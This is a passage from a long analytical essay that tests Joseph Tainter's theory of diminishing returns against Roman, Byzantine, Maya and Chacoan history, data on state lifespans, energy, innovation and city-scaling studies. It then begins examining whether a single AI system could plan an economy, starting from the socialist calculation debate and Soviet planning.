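Taxes paid for the army, and agriculture provided about 90 percent of the revenue. According to Tainter, a farmer who owned his land owed about a third of his crop in tax. One writer of the time complained that taxes had doubled between 324 and 364. The amount due didn't depend on the harvest, and villages had to pay for people who had died or left. Wealthy landowners got their land under-assessed, and the government collected the difference from everyone else. Farmers who fell into debt lost their land and became tenants, who paid half their crop in rent.

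Tainter thinks this drove farmers off the land. He reports that under the emperor Valens (364–378), between a third and a half of the arable land in some provinces was deserted, as was more than a third of the emperor's estates around Carthage in 422. He rejects exhausted soil as the main reason because Egypt had just as much abandoned land, even though the Nile renewed its soil every year.

Archaeologists have since found a more prosperous countryside. In the 1950s Georges Tchalenko published a survey of villages in the limestone hills of northern Syria, where farmers kept building solid stone houses long after taxes had supposedly ruined them. Heather draws on this and on later field surveys, which found dense rural settlement in the fourth century across much of the empire, though not in northern Gaul or Italy. Cyrrhus, where Tainter says more than a sixth of the land was deserted in 451,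 is also in northern Syria. Officials called land deserted when nobody paid tax on it, so a tax register could list a lot of deserted land in a region where farming was going well.

The archaeology is evidence against the idea that the economy was exhausted, but people who can afford a tax may still resent it. Tainter cites Balkan miners who joined the Goths as a group in 378, and revolts in the West in 417, 435–437 and 442. Some accounts describe people in Gaul welcoming the invaders as liberators.

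### Invasion and the survival of the East

Heather puts the main cause of the fall outside the empire. The Huns moved west in the 370s and pushed Goths and others across the frontier in groups too large for the army to destroy. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage, and with it the West's richest remaining source of taxes. Each lost province reduced revenue, which shrank the army and led to the loss of more provinces. Tainter describes the same spiral, but he and Heather disagree about the condition of the West when it began.

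Some of Tainter's best evidence comes too late to settle this. In 444–445 the emperor Valentinian III publicly admitted that more taxes on landowners or merchants would be devastating, and he still had to impose a new sales tax of about 4 percent. But this was five years after the loss of Carthage, and Heather would also expect the government to have run out of money after the invasions.

Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), also emphasises invasion, and collects evidence of what people lost. After the empire fell, good pottery, tiled roofs and small change became rare in much of the West, including among ordinary households. Tainter had argued that the return on complexity rose after the collapse, since the new kingdoms cost less to run. Both could be right, because a society can get more for each unit it spends and still be poorer. In the invented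 example of five layers of administration, going back to one layer raises the average benefit per layer from 39 to 100 but reduces the net benefit from 95 to 80.

Tainter also claims that the Germanic kingdoms resisted invaders better than the late empire had. This is doubtful. When an army stopped Attila in Gaul in 451, the Western Empire still existed. The Vandal kingdom in Africa fell to an army from Constantinople within a century, and the Visigothic kingdom in Spain fell to the Arabs soon after 711.

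The survival of the eastern half of the empire is the hardest fact for the theory to explain. The East had the same kind of administration, shaped by the same reforms, and it outlived the West by almost a thousand years. Tainter answers that the East was richer and less exposed. By the estimate he uses, the western budget was a third of the eastern one, and the West had a northern frontier more than twice as long to defend, so it had less than a sixth as much revenue per kilometre of that frontier. The sea between Europe and Asia also protected the East's richest provinces from anyone who broke through on the Danube.

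Tainter counts the East's wealth as part of his theory, because a richer population gets a better return from the same administration. He adds that the East could not have collapsed anyway, because a rival was ready to take it over, and that it later recovered from its own crisis by simplifying. But if wealth and geography explain which half fell, complexity explains little of the difference, since both halves had it. Tainter calls the western collapse inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with a system that worked for centuries under better conditions.

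### The Maya and Chaco

The Maya of the southern lowlands, in and around northern Guatemala, lived at about 200 people per square kilometre and fed themselves with terraces, canals and raised fields. Their cities competed in war and in building, and Tainter thinks that monuments and carvings of tortured captives served to frighten off attackers. Sixty percent of all dated monuments went up between 687 and 756. The number of centres putting up dated monuments later fell from 19 in 790 to 12 in 810 and 3 in 830, and the last full date is 889. By one estimate, the population fell from 3 million to 450,000 in 75 years. Skeletons show widespread malnutrition, and at Tikal, the largest city, men became shorter in the last centuries before the collapse. Tainter concludes that people were supporting more and more construction and getting no more food for it. However, population growth alone could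 have caused the hunger. Tainter also thought that droughts in the region tended to be minor, but in 1995 David Hodell and colleagues reported that lake sediments from Yucatán recorded an exceptionally dry period between about 800 and 1000. Falling returns may have left the Maya unable to cope with the drought, but the drought makes it harder to say how much falling returns contributed to the collapse.

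The Chacoans of northwestern New Mexico are a better fit. Their large planned buildings, called Great Houses, seem to have been centres of a network that shared food, so that a village with a failed harvest could draw on one with a good year. This works only if harvests fail at different times. The first outlying Great Houses stood about 54 kilometres apart on average, but the gap shrank to 31 and then 17 kilometres, and more of the new ones were in the dry interior. If the harvests of any two communities have a correlation of 0.3, pooling four harvests reduces the swings in food per head to 69 percent of what one community would face alone. Pooling sixteen reduces them to 59 percent, and pooling sixty-four to 56 percent. But if the sixty-four are so close together that the correlation rises to 0.5, the swings rise to 71 percent, and the members are less secure than when there were four.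 Meanwhile, the Chacoans were building more than ever. Construction stopped around 1132, and a drought lasted from 1134 to 1181. Tainter says the drought can't have been the cause, because the Chacoans had survived three earlier ones. That holds only if the earlier droughts were as bad, and by his own figures rainfall was above average in at most a fifth of the years in this one.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

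If societies keep adding complexity and using up their reserves, old states should be more likely to fall than young ones. Researchers can test this by comparing the lifespans of many states.

Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifespans of empires followed an exponential distribution, which means that an old empire was as likely to collapse in any given year as a new one. If h is the chance of ending in any one year, the share of empires that reach age t is e^(−ht). With a yearly chance of 1 in 200, for example, 37 percent of empires reach their 200th year, and 37 percent of those reach their 400th.

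The sample was small, with 42 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600, according to Luke Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). A standard way to check for ageing is to fit a Weibull curve, in which the risk of ending can rise or fall steadily with age. With 42 lifespans, a fit that shows no ageing is still compatible with a yearly risk about 70 percent higher at age 200 than at age 20. Kemp also mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties that found a power law, under which the yearly risk halves whenever a dynasty's age doubles, so the oldest dynasties would be the safest.

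In 2023 Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues published a larger test in the journal PNAS. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they studied 324 states from MOROS, a dataset Kemp had compiled, and 291 from Seshat, a separate historical databank. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. In both datasets, a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed roughly constant.

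The levelling off doesn't quite fit Tainter's view that burdens keep growing. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) compares states with people, whose risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years. The risk for states shows no such increase after their second century. This could result from selection. If weak states fall early, the survivors are unusually sturdy, which can hide a rising risk in each of them. Selection is less able to explain the rise in the first two centuries, because losing the weakest states early makes the average risk fall with age.

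However, a different kind of selection could produce some of the rise. Historians are less likely to know about a state that lasted only twenty years. Kemp also included a state in MOROS only if its institutions could work without the ruler's charisma, which leaves out kingdoms that ended when their founder died. Suppose the true risk is 0.5 percent a year at every age, and the records miss half of the states that ended within fifty years. The risk in the first fifty years would then appear to be only 0.27 percent a year, and the risk would seem to rise with age even though it didn't. This bias would mainly affect the early decades, so it probably doesn't account for a rise that lasts two hundred years.

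The datasets also record endings that aren't collapses. Kemp warns that an end date in MOROS may mark a complete breakdown, a change of dynasty in China, or Rome's change from republic to empire. Tainter wouldn't count the last two as collapses. The Maya, one of Tainter's main cases, are missing from MOROS because Kemp left out societies that might not qualify as states or had very uncertain dates.

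Even if states do age, complexity is only one of the things that may build up over two centuries. Soil wears out, forests shrink, cities become more crowded and disease spreads more easily, a few families accumulate land, and their heirs fight over it. Scheffer and colleagues list several of these possible causes alongside complexity. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes "are often just triggers", and that whether they bring a society down depends on its internal condition. This matches Tainter's account of how collapse happens, but leaves open what weakened the society.

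*Resilience* lists crises among the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, with a slower recovery each time. The 1145 crisis came at about the time the Chacoan network failed. But the Chacoans began building Great Houses only around 900, so their hierarchy can't have caused the two earlier crises, and it was gone by 1285. Something else, perhaps the soil or the climate, must have been able to gradually weaken these societies.

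Size doesn't seem to shorten a state's life either. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities since 3400 BC, includes nearly 700 large ones that lasted at least fifty years. States became much bigger after 500 BC, but they lasted no longer than before, and most ended within a few centuries. If each level of administration had made a state more fragile, we might expect the bigger ones to have ended sooner. Perhaps better roads and record-keeping offset any added fragility. Size is also only a rough guide to complexity. A proper test would compare states of the same age to see whether those with more offices and levels of control were more likely to fall.

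### Complexity or extraction?

Kemp has his own theory, in which diminishing returns come from a state's extraction of resources. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources from a population by coercion and impose rules on it. He contributed a chapter called "Diminishing Returns on Extraction" to *How Worlds Collapse* (2023) and set out the argument at length in *Goliath's Curse* (2025).

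In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp said that settlements tend to start out fairly equal. But power helps people get more power, so wealth and authority gather in fewer hands, and the society becomes unstable once inequality is high. According to the Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of one of his talks, he thinks that rising inequality was behind every major collapse, and that elites block reforms because they benefit from the system. The International Environment Forum's summary of his views adds that collapse often improved the lives of ordinary people, who escaped taxation and went back to farming for themselves.

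A taxpayer might not be able to tell the two theories apart. Suppose a village pays 10 units in tax and once received 15 in protection and irrigation, but now receives 8. On Tainter's account, the same tax buys less because the problems have become harder, while on Kemp's, the governor is keeping more of it. The village would be better off without the state in both cases, but different kinds of evidence can distinguish the two theories.

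| Evidence | If complexity is the main cause | If extraction is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A complex society with little inequality | Becomes fragile | Stays stable |
| A simple society with great inequality | Stays stable | Becomes fragile |
| A reform that shares out wealth but keeps every office | Brings little lasting relief | Restores support |
| The elite's living standards before a collapse | Fall with everyone else's | Hold up or improve |

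Tainter's three cases offer some of this evidence, but it is mixed. The late Roman Empire seems to fit Kemp's account. Rich landowners avoided tax and bought the land of farmers who couldn't, and large estates grew while cities shrank. Resilience reports one calculation that wealth inequality in the late Western Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum.

The Maya fit this account less well. At Tikal, people buried in rich tombs were on average seven centimetres taller than others by the early Classic period, centuries before the collapse. In the last centuries before the collapse, men in both groups became shorter. If the elite had simply been taking a bigger share, elite men should have stayed tall.

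Chaco fits Tainter's theory even better. It was certainly unequal, since 21 percent of burials in the canyon's Great Houses had turquoise beads, against less than 1 percent in the villages. But Tainter says the canyon's rulers had no real power to force anyone to take part. Some of the best farming communities in the south seem to have left first, as the network became worse at protecting its members from bad harvests. The loss of benefits explains why they left, even if the rulers took no more than before.

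Such cases also don't establish Kemp's claim about every major collapse. Inequality rises in many societies that last for centuries, so finding it before a collapse doesn't prove much on its own. To show that unequal societies collapsed more often, researchers would have to measure inequality both in societies that collapsed and in ones that lasted, perhaps from the sizes of houses or the contents of graves. Complexity and extraction are also hard to separate as causes, because a new corps of tax collectors adds to both.

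### Societies that did not fall

Tainter's three cases have the same problem, because all of them are societies that collapsed. To show that falling returns cause collapse, he would also need to know how often returns fell in societies that survived. The Eastern Empire survived with much the same taxes and officials as the West.

For now, the historical record supports the first part of his theory better than the last. Rome's profits from conquest clearly shrank, and the later Chacoan outposts probably added little security for the labour they took. It is also plausible that a society with no reserve falls to a shock it would once have survived, although Rome spent its savings on a plague and a war, not on officials. Whether complexity was the main cause of any of these collapses is much less certain. Invaders, drought, exhausted mines and greedy landowners explain much of the same evidence,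 and none of the studies of states' lifespans measured what states got for their spending.

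## How have societies escaped or postponed the limit?

Many states with expensive governments lasted for centuries, so rising costs don't lead straight to collapse. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, Tainter (1996) argued that such states could survive only if they kept finding more energy. By 2006 he had added a second way to survive, which was to cut complexity deliberately. Societies have also tried to get more out of their organisation by keeping better records and inventing new technology.

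### Simplification in Byzantium

The Eastern Roman (Byzantine) Empire nearly disappeared in the seventh century. It fought a 26-year war with Persia, won back the provinces it had lost, and then lost them again to Arab armies. According to the historian John Haldon's *Survival of the Slimmest?*, by 642 the empire had lost more than half its territory and three-quarters of its resources in less than ten years.

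Tainter argues that the Byzantine Empire survived by becoming simpler. The emperor Heraclius halved military pay in 616, and the government halved it again around 659. It still couldn't afford its army, so it gave soldiers land in return for hereditary military service. It also merged the civil administration of the provinces into the army and simplified its finances. Diocletian had met a similar crisis by doubling the army and raising taxes, but the Byzantine emperors had too few taxpayers left to copy him.

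On this account, soldiers who had lived on taxes now grew their own food, and they fought better because they were defending their own farms. The empire regained Greece in the eighth century and nearly doubled in size after 840. By the early eleventh century it was the leading power in its region.

Historians doubt that the government made any such bargain in the seventh century. deRosen (2024), reviewing a book by Haldon, reports that Haldon calls the idea of "farmer-soldiers" at this date absurd, but then cites two legal texts from the mid-eighth century as evidence that the army was turning into something like a militia. In *Oikoi stratiōtikoi*, Cosentino also finds no single great reform. He traces the registers of households that owed military service to the second half of the eighth century, about a century after the land grants Tainter describes, and admits that much of this is speculation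 because so few documents survive.

Cosentino's evidence also suggests that the state shifted some of its costs instead of removing them. He discusses an eighth-century ruling on soldiers who had married into a family and whose marriages then failed. The soldier could keep his pay and booty, but his father-in-law could reclaim what he had spent on the soldier's weapons, clothing and upkeep. So the state still paid wages, while a family covered much of the rest. In 801 an abbot praised the empress Irene for ending a charge that widows had to pay when their soldier husbands died. Haldon says that the rural population bore much of the cost of the empire's survival. Tainter lists shifting costs onto others as a separate strategy for coping with complexity and warns that it works only for a time.

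The new system was still complex in some ways. By the ninth century, the state kept lists of military families in the provinces and another list in Constantinople. It had several lines of forts, a chain of fire beacons from the frontier to the capital, and special commands to guard the mountain passes. Constantine V (741–775) created a small elite force with better pay, and the army relied more on full-time soldiers as the state recovered. The tenth-century conquests therefore came as the army was becoming more professional again, so it is hard to credit them to cheap farmer-soldiers.

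The soldiers probably did not fight better at first, either. Haldon says the army had little success in major battles in the later seventh century and learned to avoid them. Arab raiders came almost every year, and farming in part of Cappadocia, in central Anatolia, almost stopped between 664 and 678. He attributes the empire's survival to geography, internal cohesion, a shared ideology, good logistics, and enough redundancy for one part of the system to make up for a failure in another. Redundancy takes resources to maintain, so his explanation is partly the opposite of Tainter's. The empire's recovery also owed a lot to the weakening of the Caliphate, its main enemy.

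Much of Byzantium's simplification was not deliberate. Invaders took the richest provinces, cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. This comes close to Tainter's definition of collapse, except that the central government survived. In *Demystifying Collapse*, Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020) object to treating collapse and sustainability as the only two options. According to a University of St Andrews summary of the paper, Byzantium shows that a system can collapse territorially but persist socially, politically and culturally.

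The Byzantine case shows that a state can learn to live on a much smaller income after a disaster. It is weaker evidence that a state can choose to simplify in time to prevent one. Tainter says that people accept this kind of change only when they can no longer keep what they have. But governments sometimes avoid new complexity by leaving a problem unsolved. His example is the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that the US Congress stopped funding in 1993 (Tainter says 2003) because its costs kept rising.

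### Conquest, coal and oil

In 1988 Tainter called a new energy subsidy the best way to avoid falling returns, or at least to offset them. In a second version of his curve, benefits rise with complexity and begin to level off, as before. The society then finds a new source of energy or a productive new technology, and the curve turns upwards again, sometimes after a delay. Eventually it levels off a second time, and the society needs another subsidy.

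An invented example shows why a subsidy helps and why it is risky. Suppose x units of organisation bring a benefit of √x, so returns diminish, and each unit costs 0.05 to run. The society does best with 100 units. If a new fuel then halves the running cost to 0.025, the best number rises to 400.

| Situation | Units | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
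| Subsidy arrives | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Society expands | 400 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Subsidy ends | 400 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The subsidy doubles the net benefit and quadruples the society's size. When the subsidy ends, the society is worse off than before the subsidy began, unless it can quickly return to 100 units. Tainter similarly argues that conquest gave ancient empires only a temporary respite, and that when they collapsed, the damage spread over a wider area.

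A conqueror can take a province's treasure only once, as Rome found. Tainter, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *Resource Transitions and Energy Gain*, add that a conqueror who then lives on each year's harvest needs a large organisation. A peasant household produces only a small surplus, so the government must collect a little from a great many households. Diocletian's officials, for example, listed the empire's taxable people and land by household and field.

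They found a similar pattern in ants that grow fungus for food. Some species grow it on insect droppings, which are rich in nutrients but scarce, and live in colonies of about 100. Leaf-cutting ants use leaves, which are less nutritious but plentiful, and their colonies can number in the millions, with specialised workers and long trails. On this view, a society may need complex organisation because its resources are thinly spread, and not only because its problems have become harder.

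Tainter and colleagues measure the quality of an energy source by its energy return on investment, the energy it delivers divided by the energy used to obtain it. At a ratio of R, a society has to put 1/R of its energy back into getting more. That share is 2 percent at a ratio of 50 and still only 10 percent at 10, but it rises to 20 percent at 5 and half at 2. A society could therefore use up its best coal for a long time and hardly notice, and then find that a similar decline in the ratio takes a large share of its energy.

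Fossil fuels have been a far bigger subsidy than conquest, partly because coal and machinery made each other cheaper. James Watt's steam engine pumped water out of mines, which made coal cheaper to dig. Cheaper coal made more engines worth building, and engines on rails carried the coal to more customers. Tainter accepts that returns increased even as the economy became more complex, although he thinks such revolutions are rare.

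Tainter also argues that complexity usually comes first and forces a society to look for energy. His main example is war in Europe. Several states had armies ten times as large in 1700 as in 1500. The cost of putting a soldier in the field rose by 500 percent in the decades before 1630, and the interest on war loans rose from 18 percent in the 1520s to 49 percent in the 1550s. As in other arms races, none of this brought lasting security. European states sustained the contest with wealth from overseas and later with fossil fuels, and Tainter stresses that they were lucky to find such sources.

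If Tainter is right that complexity usually comes before the energy to support it, a society can become more complex before it knows whether it can sustain the change. But in two of his own cases, the energy came before much of the complexity. Tainter and colleagues say that coal stimulated the Industrial Revolution, and that the wealth from Rome's conquests disrupted the Republic and led to a permanent emperor with a court. Complexity and energy probably drive each other, and a few selected histories can't establish which usually comes first.

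It is equally hard to say when the present energy subsidy will run out. In 2003, Tainter and colleagues expected renewable energy to bring a low return, which would mean scattered production and probably lower living standards. However, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023. Cost doesn't directly measure energy return, but a source that required nearly as much energy as it delivered would be unlikely to become this cheap. Tainter says the right subsidies can support complexity for centuries. AI that is cheap to run might be another kind of subsidy, lowering the cost of administrators instead of fuel.

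### Writing, money and records

A government can also reduce the work of coordination by handling information better. An official with a written list of what each village owes doesn't have to remember it or send someone to ask. If records make each layer of administration more useful, a state can grow larger before adding another layer stops being worthwhile.

In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020), Jaeweon Shin, Michael Holton Price, David Wolpert and colleagues looked for this effect in data on hundreds of societies in 30 regions over thousands of years. The data came from Seshat, the historical databank that also supplied some of the evidence on whether states age. They had nine measures for each society. Four describe its scale (population, territory, capital size, and levels of hierarchy), and the other five cover government, infrastructure,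 writing, kinds of text, and money.

The nine measures tend to rise together, so Shin and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method that condenses many related measures into a few summary scores. The first score, which rises with all nine measures, accounts for about three-quarters of the differences between societies. The second separates societies that are large for their level of development from those that are unusually good at handling information. Comparing the two scores let them see what tended to grow at each stage.

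Shin and colleagues found that societies develop in three stages. Small societies mostly grow in size. Past what the researchers call the Scale Threshold, growth in size slows relative to improvements in writing, money and government. Past a second point, the Information Threshold, societies again mostly grow in size. Societies differ most between the two thresholds and become more alike after the second. Shin and colleagues suggest that a society that grows large without better ways of handling information may be prone to collapse, even without an outside shock.

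This fits the idea that poor information limits the size of a state, but it doesn't prove that writing and money remove the limit. Large states may adopt writing because they are already planning to expand, or because they can afford scribes. The scoring could also produce part of the pattern, because a society that already has writing, several kinds of text and coins can score little higher on these measures, while its population can keep growing. Further change would then appear mainly as growth in scale, even if better records had not contributed to that growth.

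The Inca Empire is an important exception. It governed perhaps ten million people without coins or ordinary writing, although its officials recorded numbers on knotted strings. A state evidently needs some way to keep accounts, but not necessarily writing.

A better test is to check which features of a society predicted later increases in its size, hierarchy and specialised government. Peter Turchin, Harvey Whitehouse, Sergey Gavrilets and colleagues (2022) did this with Seshat data in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. The best predictors were productive agriculture and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Large states may still have needed records to govern, but agriculture and war seem to better explain why they became large.

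Better information can even add to the burden, as when Diocletian's tax register made it easier to collect more from every farm. Tainter notes that people at the top of a hierarchy tend to receive the benefits of complexity while those at the bottom pay for it, and that those at the top are poorly informed about the costs. Accurate reports could lead rulers to stop adding offices that do too little good, but only if the rulers want to know the costs and the people writing the reports have no reason to hide them.

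Training people to handle information also brings diminishing returns. Tainter cites a 1924 Soviet study that found each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by an average of 14.5 percent. The third year added 8 percent, and the fourth to sixth added 4 or 5 percent each.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Innovation can restart growth as a new fuel can, and Tainter puts both on the same rising curve. But he thinks research has diminishing returns of its own, because scientists solve the easier problems first. One of his examples is American health care, where life expectancy divided by the share of national income spent on health fell by nearly 60 percent between 1930 and 1982. Yet life expectancy itself rose by about 15 years over that period. The ratio also doesn't separate the effect of medicine from that of better food, housing and sanitation, which also lengthened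 lives.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) made a much more thorough study in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. In the United States, the number of researchers rose by a factor of 23 from the 1930s to the early twenty-first century, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Dividing 23 by 41 gives 0.56, so the economy's efficiency was growing a little over half as fast as before.

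"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity was falling in chipmaking, farming and medicine. For decades, chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

These numbers depend on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling it meant adding another 2,300. Doubling a chip with 10 billion transistors means adding over four million times as many, and takes about 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher is therefore adding far more transistors, and returns seem to diminish only because we measure progress in doublings. It isn't obvious that a doubling is always worth the same.

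For the whole economy, the choice of measure matters less. American income per head rose roughly five- or sixfold over the period, so a 1 percent improvement added five or six times as much income at the end as at the start. If research productivity fell by a factor of 41, the gain in income from each researcher still fell by a factor of about seven or eight. This calculation assumes that research caused all the growth in efficiency, which is doubtful. It also ignores foreign research, which American companies use heavily.

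Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Joseph Tainter counted American patents in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010). They found that between 1974 and 2005, patents per inventor fell by more than a fifth, while the average team behind a patent grew by about half. They took this as evidence that inventing was becoming more complex and bringing lower returns.

Taken together, the two figures slightly weaken this conclusion. If teams had grown by half and each inventor had worked on as many patents as before, patents per inventor would have fallen by a third. They fell by less, so the average inventor must have worked on more patents. Inventors were sharing the work among more people, perhaps because the problems were harder or because specialists found it easier to work together.

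Patents are also a poor measure of invention. A patent on a minor change to a bottle cap counts as much as one on a new drug, and many inventions are never patented. Companies may file patents mainly to keep competitors away. If patents become easier to get, inventors can look more productive without having any more new ideas.

More recent evidence makes the picture less clear. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag, Jack Liang and colleagues, 2025) matched 45 years of patents to records of American firms. It found that patents per researcher were rising, with little sign of a general fall in high-quality patents. The link between a firm's patents and its growth was also fairly stable. The growth that had declined was unrelated to patents.

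This doesn't directly contradict the study by Strumsky and her colleagues, because a firm's researchers are not the same group as the inventors named on patents. But it challenges the idea that slow growth must mean research is running out of easy discoveries, since ageing populations, weaker competition or something else may be holding growth back. Evidence that research takes more people than it used to is still strong in cases such as computer chips, where we can measure the result without counting patents.

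### Larger cities

If having more people around makes everyone more productive, growth could offset some of these falling returns. Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo, Dirk Helbing and colleagues (2007) found this effect in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*. They compared cities of different sizes using the equation

Y = Y₀N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is a quantity such as its total wages or length of roads, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, the quantity keeps pace with the population. If β is more than 1, larger cities have more of it per head. The last column below works out what each exponent implies for a city twice as large.

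| Quantity | β | Difference per head in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Inventors | 1.25 | 19% more |
| Total wages | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Road surface | 0.83 | 11% less |

Larger cities have more patents, higher wages and less road per person than smaller ones, which looks like the opposite of diminishing returns. A city is usually more complex than a town, so returns can rise with complexity. But crime per person also rises with city size, and people have to pay for police, courts and locks.

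A city twice as large as another has about 21 percent more patents per head but also 19 percent more inventors per head, so each inventor produces only 1 or 2 percent more. Big cities seem to do well mainly because they have more inventors per head, many of whom may have moved there from smaller places. Gathering inventors in big cities therefore can't do much to reverse a national fall in patents per inventor. These figures also compare different cities at one time rather than following one city as it grows.

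Bettencourt and colleagues don't expect larger cities to remove the limit. In their model, a city uses its output to grow, and when β is above 1, a larger city grows proportionally faster. If this continued, the population would become infinite at a definite date. The city would run short of resources first, and would then stagnate or shrink unless a major innovation restarted its growth. Repeated innovations would produce the same series of rises as Tainter's second curve, but each would have to come after a shorter interval than the one before.

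### Growth with falling returns

The period since the Industrial Revolution shows that output can keep rising for a long time while returns fall. The number of researchers grew so quickly that technology kept improving even as each researcher achieved less. Some of this growth came from a larger population and some from sending more people to university. More countries also began doing research, so scientists everywhere could use discoveries from more places.

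These sources can't last forever. Tainter cites the economist F. M. Scherer, who observed that if research has to keep growing faster than the economy, everyone will eventually have to be a scientist. Suppose 1 percent of workers do research and, as the American figures suggest, their number has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. If the workforce stays the same size, every worker will be a researcher in about 86 years. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak in the 2080s, so the supply of researchers will probably grow more slowly unless AI systems can do the research.

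Even so, it is mathematically possible for a society to grow for centuries with diminishing returns. In the earlier example, x units bring a benefit of √x. If the number of units grows by 2 percent a year, the benefit grows by about 1 percent a year, even though each extra unit adds less than the one before. After 300 years, the society has about 380 times as many units and almost 20 times the benefit, while an extra unit adds only about a twentieth of what it added at the start.

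For this growth to be worthwhile, the cost of an extra unit also has to fall at least as fast as its return, which drops by about 1 percent a year. Otherwise, the society will eventually spend more on new units than they bring in. A society can therefore tolerate falling returns as long as it keeps finding more inputs and reducing their cost.

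## What would one AI system have to do to run a whole economy?

In a market economy, millions of people share the work of deciding what to produce, and few of them think about the economy as a whole. A dominant AI system would have to do that work itself or arrange for others to do it. It would need to calculate a plan, learn the facts the plan depends on, and get people and machines to carry it out. Abundant thinking capacity would help most with the calculation, and less with finding out that a pump in a distant mine is about to fail or getting someone to fix it.

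### The debate over central planning

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government could not run an economy efficiently. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells machines and raw materials, so these have no market prices. A planner might know how to build a bridge with 100 tonnes of steel, or with 60 tonnes of steel and 500 tonnes of concrete. Without prices, the planner can't tell which bridge leaves more for everyone else.

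Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins later argued that working out the right prices would mean solving thousands of equations, which nobody could do in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for each good, raise it if people wanted more than was available, and lower it if some was left over. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that he could now simply answer "so what's the trouble?" He said a computer would solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from the age before electronics.

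Lange was more cautious in the rest of his article. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that a big enough computer might be too expensive. In those cases he would keep the market. He also expected people to keep buying consumer goods in shops, and their purchases would show whether the computer's forecasts were right.

By then, Hayek had a different objection, which he made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He accepted that finding the best plan would be pure logic for someone who had all the facts, but nobody has them all. One person knows about a machine that stands idle on Thursdays, and another knows about a ship leaving half empty. Much of this knowledge is out of date before anyone could send it to a central planner.

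Hayek argued that prices let people act on facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it. Some switch to other metals, whose prices then rise too. Hardly any of these people need to know about the mine. A planner would have to learn of the closure, work out who could most easily manage with less tin, and tell them to use less.

### Soviet planning in practice

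The Soviet Union never calculated a single best plan for its whole economy. Its planning agency, Gosplan, worked mainly with balance sheets. The one for steel compared the expected supply from mills, stocks and imports with what everyone needed. If supply fell short, officials ordered more steel or gave some users less. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post on the history of Soviet planning, harshly criticizes this system of balance sheets and manual calculation.

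Each correction upset other balances. Suppose users want 100 tonnes of steel, each tonne of steel takes 0.4 tonnes of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel to mine. The 100 tonnes of steel require 40 tonnes of coal, which require 8 more tonnes of steel, which require another 3.2 tonnes of coal, and so on. The mills have to make about 108.7 tonnes of steel in all. The chain is easy to follow to its end with two goods, but officials working on paper with thousands of balances could follow each chain only a short way.

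Soviet planners kept the number of balances manageable by grouping goods together. The British economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million, counting particular ball bearings and sizes of brown shoe separately. Gosplan's balances covered roughly 2,000 groups of goods, or one for every 6,000 products, and ministries and supply agencies filled in the details. Hayek had expected this problem, since statistics have to treat things as identical even when they differ in quality or location. For example, the total supply of ball bearings could match the total demand while a tractor factory still lacked the size it needed.

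Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), a review of Francis Spufford's historical novel *Red Plenty*, identifies this kind of misallocation as the main Soviet problem in the book. A good factory could stand idle because it lacked a single input. Managers judged by the number of products they made did better with ten million bad ones than with slightly fewer good ones. They also had reasons to understate what they could produce and overstate what they needed. Planners knew this and adjusted the figures, so the final plan depended a lot on bargaining.

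The Soviet record is weak evidence about whether a powerful computer could calculate a detailed plan, because nobody there tried it. It is better evidence that planners get bad information from people whose careers depend on what they report. It also shows that a badly planned economy can last, since central planning survived from the late 1920s until around 1990.

### Calculating the plan

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised an early form of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within a set of limits. The variables are the amounts of each activity, such as tonnes of steel from a particular mill, and the constraints are limits such as the available coal. "Linear" means that making ten times as much takes ten times the inputs.

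Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked how much computing this would take for a whole economy. For n variables, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee he knew of made the number of steps proportional to

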